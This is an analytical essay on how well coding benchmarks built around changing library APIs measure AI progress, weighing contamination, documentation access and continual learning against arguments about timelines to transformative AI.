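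Remembering an API isn't cheating, since programmers do it all the time, but a test should exclude tasks that the model has already seen. DevBench reduces this risk with newly written tasks, but *LibEvoBench* takes its API Calling tasks from public GitHub projects that the models may have seen in training. *LibEvoBench* argues that memorisation can't explain most of the results, partly because it would have produced the same scores for all versions, whereas the models did worse on newer ones. This argument is weak because code for older versions has been public for longer, so models have had more opportunity to memorise it, and that could also cause the decline. A better argument is that scores also declined on the two tasks that don't use GitHub code.

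### The tests expire

The protection from contamination lasts only until developers train new models on the API. Roberts and colleagues expect benchmarks to have "ever-shorter shelf lives" as training cutoffs move later. API tests are especially vulnerable because a new model can learn the answers from ordinary code and documentation for the new version, which developers have good reason to collect, even if the test itself isn't in the training data.

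A score may therefore rise because of a later training cutoff, without any improvement in programming. For example, Model A's successor might score 70% closed-book on the same new APIs, up from 40%, but 76% with documentation, up from 75%. (These numbers are also invented.) The successor looks like a much better programmer if judged by the closed-book score alone, but the small gain with documentation suggests that the developer mainly updated the training data. GPT-5.4's improvement over GPT-5.1 on evolving PyTorch functions could likewise come from newer training data or better programming ability.

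GitChameleon 2.0 may already have reached this stage for many of the models tested, since Misra and colleagues report that the release year made no significant difference in most settings. A change in its scores is therefore weak evidence of how models handle new software.

### Controls for cutoff and familiarity

As a control, LibEvoBench tests stable APIs from the same release alongside the evolving ones. If a new model improves equally on both, it has probably become more capable in general. If it improves only on the evolving APIs, newer training data is the more likely cause.

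LibEvoBench compares the two scores with a retention rate, which is the score on evolving APIs as a percentage of the score on stable ones. In the invented example, A would retain 50% and B 86%. But a model that does badly on both kinds of API can still have a high retention rate. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 retained 87.8% and the 397-billion-parameter version 85.9%, though the smaller model ranked twelfth of thirteen and the larger one tenth. LibEvoBench therefore leaves retention out of its overall score.

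Another control is to keep replacing the tasks. Roberts and colleagues recommend releasing benchmarks in stages, and LiveCodeBench adds problems as new contests take place. Two models can then be compared on tasks published after both of their training cutoffs. The older models have to attempt the new tasks too, because these may be easier or harder than the old ones, and a change in the tasks can look like progress. Using only new tasks also makes the tests smaller. If only 40 tasks are newer than both cutoffs, the standard error for a model that solves half of them is about 8 percentage points, and by the time more tasks are available, developers will have released models with later cutoffs.

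Researchers can invent API changes, as in CodeUpdateArena, instead of waiting for maintainers to change real libraries. This lets them create as many tasks as they need after any model's cutoff and replace tasks that have been published. They have to supply documentation, since no model could otherwise know about an invented change, so the test measures whether the model can apply new information. The disadvantage is that an invented change usually stands alone, while maintainers change real APIs for a reason and often change several related functions at once. A model that handles an extra `reverse` argument in `numpy.argsort` may still struggle with a real release such as Next.js 16, where using a new feature can also require a change to the project's configuration.

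## What do the scores show about progress toward transformative AI?

Closed-book scores on recent APIs provide almost no evidence about how far away transformative AI is. Even if a model were about to transform the economy, its training data couldn't include a parameter name that somebody chose after training ended. Open-book results are more informative, especially when a model is given the right documentation and still writes the old call, but they cover a small part of what transformative AI would have to do.

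### Two opposite readings of one failure

A pessimist could take GPT-4o-mini's use of `bw` in its Seaborn call as a sign that language models only repeat their training data, where `bw` was common, and so are far from doing original research or running a company. An optimist could reply that the model only needed a manual, as a programmer would after a year away from Seaborn, and that the mistake shows nothing about its capability.

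Language models can do more than repeat their training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved most of the tasks in CodeUpdateArena once it could read about the invented API changes, and Claude Opus 4.8's score on new Rust APIs almost doubled when it could see compiler errors.

Missing documentation explains many more of the failures, but some occur even when documentation is available. Agents in Vercel's test often didn't open the documentation, and a model in Upstash's test wrote an old pattern despite having the current documentation. Providing documentation doesn't give a model the ability to notice that it might be wrong, or to drop a habit that the documentation contradicts.

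The writers who make the broader versions of these arguments don't base them on API benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, comes closest to doing so. In an October 2025 interview, *AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why coding agents had been so little help with nanochat, his 8,000-line program for building a small chatbot. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) Karpathy complained that the agents bloated the code, misunderstood it and kept using deprecated APIs.

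Karpathy's main example was a routine he had written to combine the results of eight graphics processors after each step of training a model. PyTorch has a standard component for this, and the agents kept trying to replace his routine with it. Patel observed that forecasts of an AI explosion assume that AI will soon automate AI research, where much of the code is new. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were longer, since models were "not very good at code that has never been written before".

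Karpathy's routine was in the code the agents were working on, so missing documentation can't explain this failure. He blamed it on the models remembering too much about how people usually write such programs. He suggested that models might do better with less stored knowledge if developers could keep the part that solves problems, which he calls the "cognitive core". If he is right, a closed-book API test rewards stored knowledge that can interfere with a model's work. But he also found the models useful for rewriting part of nanochat in Rust, a language he knew less well. For that task, he had a working Python version and tests to check the result.

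### The continual-learning argument

A stronger argument for long timelines is that models can reason about new things but don't keep what they learn. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. A model can do some of this within a session, but the next session starts from the same weights.

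In the Seaborn case, a programmer who sees the warning about `bw` will probably remember it next month. A model given the warning can correct the call just as well, but in a new session it is as likely to write `bw` as before. A single parameter hardly matters, but a job involves thousands of such details, many of them specific to one employer.

Patel doubts that written instructions can make up for this. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. No child would learn to play this way, however good the notes. He also reports that Claude Code, which condenses long sessions into summaries, would undo an optimisation he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for it.

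Karpathy describes the same gap in terms of memory. He compares what a model has in its prompt to working memory and what it has in its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. People seem to move some of the day's experience into long-term memory while they sleep, and models have no equivalent. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue more generally in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is far too complex for any agent to capture, so an agent needs to update its approximations continuously. Software that changes with every release is one example.

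The training experiments support part of this argument. Fine-tuning small models on a function's new documentation taught them almost nothing they could use, whereas a programmer can usually apply a new parameter after reading about it once.

Patel (2025) comes close to discussing new SDKs in a later essay, *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, while people don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

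The dilemma is too simple, at least for public software. Patel himself agrees that it makes sense to train a skill once and share it with every copy of the model. A developer who teaches a model Next.js 16 saves many users from having to supply the documentation, so the training would be worthwhile even if the model could learn the framework by itself.

The argument is more convincing for knowledge that only one workplace needs. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it was easy to train a model to do this. But the training would have to fit how her laboratory prepares slides, and the model would need more training for the next small task. Building a training process for each task would cost more than it saved.

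In his forecasts, Patel treats the problem as a delay. In June 2025, he put even odds on AI learning white-collar work on the job as well as a person by 2032. He expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped.

The argument's weakest step is from "models don't retain what they learn" to "transformative AI has to wait". *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects that step. It argues that even current models could have a transformational effect without continual learning, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do instead of waiting for them to fit existing jobs. This is plausible, since factories and offices have adapted to less flexible machines. But it is much less clear that reorganisation alone would produce a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which is a demanding standard.

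### Can notes and long contexts replace learning?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks models may not need to learn the way employees do. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said that a new engineer might take six months to understand a codebase, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. He estimated that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He thought that broad training and learning within the context might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't sure. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

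Patel objected that coding is unusual because the code already contains so much of what a programmer needs to know. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it shows that reading can replace months of experience if the knowledge is available as text. They disagree less about coding than about how much of the knowledge needed for other jobs has been, or could be, written down.

Most knowledge about APIs is written down. One line in a project's AGENTS.md file, such as "Seaborn is pinned at 0.13.0; use `bw_adjust`", preserves the lesson for every later session. A note on how smooth a violin plot should be for a particular audience would be much harder to write, because an experienced analyst may know this without being able to state a rule.

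Long contexts also have limits within software. At 1,000 tokens per function, the PyTorch changes alone that CodeSync counted would fill more than four million tokens. A model therefore has to select what to read, and so identify where its memory might be wrong. Patel said that people report worse performance with very long contexts. Amodei replied that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they later offer, and called it an engineering problem.

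Some of the best evidence for the substitutes comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a compiled copy that it can run any number of times. The benchmark's lead developer, Tom Adamczewski, said in a podcast about it that models could work through many times their context length by summarising as they went. They had rebuilt a program that converts the text format CommonMark into web pages. The original has about 16,000 lines of C, and he guessed that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to rebuild it without AI.

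This task tests learning from documentation on a much larger scale than any of the API tests. It also suits a model that relies on notes and summaries, because the model can always compare its program with the original to see what is left to do. The CommonMark converter's source code is public, so models may have seen it in training. At the time of the podcast, models had not finished the hardest programs, which have around 100,000 lines.

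Karpathy's change of mind also counts in favour of Amodei's view. Willison (2026) quotes a February 2026 post in which Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he had begun to write most of his code by instructing agents. The agents had become useful to him within months, although models still didn't learn continually. His post was about programming, though, where Patel expects written notes to work best.

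There is less evidence outside programming. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes a start-up whose founders think a main reason companies gain little from AI is that a few experts hold knowledge that isn't written down. It cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of executives said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's earnings. Many other things could explain that gap. Devotion's product learns how an organisation works and adds this information to the prompts of other companies' models, so the start-up is betting that giving models better written information can solve the problem.

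Researchers are also working on storing new knowledge in a model's weights. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a method with a "sleep" phase. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains the method in detail. The model holds new information in short-term memory during use, then moves it into newly activated parameters during sleep to avoid overwriting older knowledge. It then trains on examples it generates for itself. In one test, the model learned languages it had never seen, with almost no loss of the ones it had learned earlier. The method also beat ordinary fine-tuning at absorbing facts from documents. None of the reported tests involved programming, and Google has not announced a product that uses the method. But if it lets a model write working code from documentation it read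 before sleeping, it would largely remove the obstacle that Patel describes.

### Time horizons, capability indices and research automation

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure broad progress. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to how long the tasks take people. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

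METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)).

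A rough calculation shows how little closed-book recall has to do with this. Suppose that a week-long programming task needs 200 library calls and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. To succeed half the time, an agent can leave an error in at most

1 − 0.5^(1/200) ≈ 0.35%

of its calls. GPT-5.4 lost more than twenty times that share of the points in LibEvoBench, even on stable APIs. Some of its rejected answers were probably valid, and a real task may use mostly familiar calls. Even so, agents that finish such tasks must correct most of their wrong guesses along the way. The time horizon includes that ability, and a closed-book test excludes it.

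The time horizon can also miss weaknesses, because METR can score most of its tasks automatically and developers can train models on tasks of this kind. Models did worse on some tasks in METR's new suite that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff had models design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. API tests can't detect this weakness in judgement either, because their questions usually have a definite right answer.

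The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167. The increase is about 16 points a year, close to the index's earlier trend of 14. One outdated fact or faulty test affects the index less than it affects a single API benchmark. But the index can't show whether a model learned an unfamiliar system or had already trained on something similar, and no particular score corresponds to transformative AI.

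Figures from inside the AI companies are the most relevant, because AI that speeds up its own development could bring transformative AI much sooner. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

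Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, and some said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. The doubling also has caveats. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to verify, progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, which would explain why the public index shows so little of it.

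These results weaken the argument from Karpathy's experience with nanochat, because AI seems to have sped up AI research within a year of his complaint. But models may still not be good at code nobody has written before. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, which can save a researcher a lot of time on ordinary code while she writes the new part herself.

### Long tasks on private code

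Work inside companies also tests whether models can use unfamiliar software, because a company's private codebase contains functions, configuration rules and conventions that a model usually can't have seen in training. An agent adding a feature has to find the right internal function, work out how to call it and avoid substituting a similar public library. An agent that could only use APIs it remembered would be nearly useless in such a codebase. Amodei told Patel that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer write any code, and that customers rarely complain about Claude Code's lack of familiarity with their codebases. He has a commercial interest in Claude Code, but his claim fits the METR findings.

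Still, private code is easier to learn than a new SDK in one respect, because it usually contains many working calls to each internal function. In NovelAPIBench, such examples helped more than a signature did. On the day an SDK comes out, the vendor's examples may be the only ones. A private codebase is also only partly unfamiliar, since it uses public programming languages and mostly public libraries. And an AI company may have trained its model on its own code, so the results from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may not hold for other employers.

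The available figures on this work are less impressive than METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI, and reports much shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

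Naam blames the messiness of real work, where goals are vaguer and nobody has prepared an automatic check. Unfamiliar internal software could contribute too. To find out how much, a company would have to compare tasks that are equally messy but differ in how much internal software they involve. For now, work on private code shows that agents can use software absent from their training data, but not how much worse they are at using it.

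### Which API results would matter

An observation is evidence about transformative AI only if it is more likely when such AI is close than when it is far away, or the reverse. Here are some invented probabilities for someone who starts out thinking that "close" and "far" are equally likely:

| Observation | Probability if close | Probability if far | Belief in "close" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
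| The model misses a post-cutoff parameter, closed-book | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| It has the right documentation and still writes the old call | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The last column is the "if close" probability divided by the sum of the two probabilities. The closed-book failure changes almost nothing because both kinds of model would usually fail. A closed-book success isn't much better evidence, since the developer may have collected newer data. The documentation failure would matter a lot if these probabilities were right and the failure were typical, but a single case could be a slip.

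How well models learn an unfamiliar system from its documentation is worth measuring, particularly if the system has many interacting parts. MirrorCode comes close to such a test, except that it uses public programs. Giving programmers the same documentation would also provide a useful comparison.

A model's ability to notice that its knowledge is out of date matters even more in unsupervised work, where nobody is there to supply the right documentation. LibEvoBench's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never searched would be serious evidence if it held up in ordinary projects, with a prompt that didn't discourage searching. The most revealing cases are silent changes, like Seaborn's `bw`. The test should also include APIs that haven't changed, because an agent that looks up everything would never miss a change but wouldn't have shown that it can recognize when its knowledge may be out of date.

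Retaining the lesson bears most directly on Patel's argument, but API benchmarks normally don't test it because they start every task afresh. A relevant test would check whether an agent that corrected `bw` on Monday uses `bw_adjust` in a new session on Friday, with only the notes it chose to keep. A stronger result would be for the agent to learn something general, such as to check Seaborn's other plotting functions for the same change. On Patel's view, a model that can't retain such lessons still lacks something essential, but the failure is mostly an inconvenience if people can reorganise work around it.
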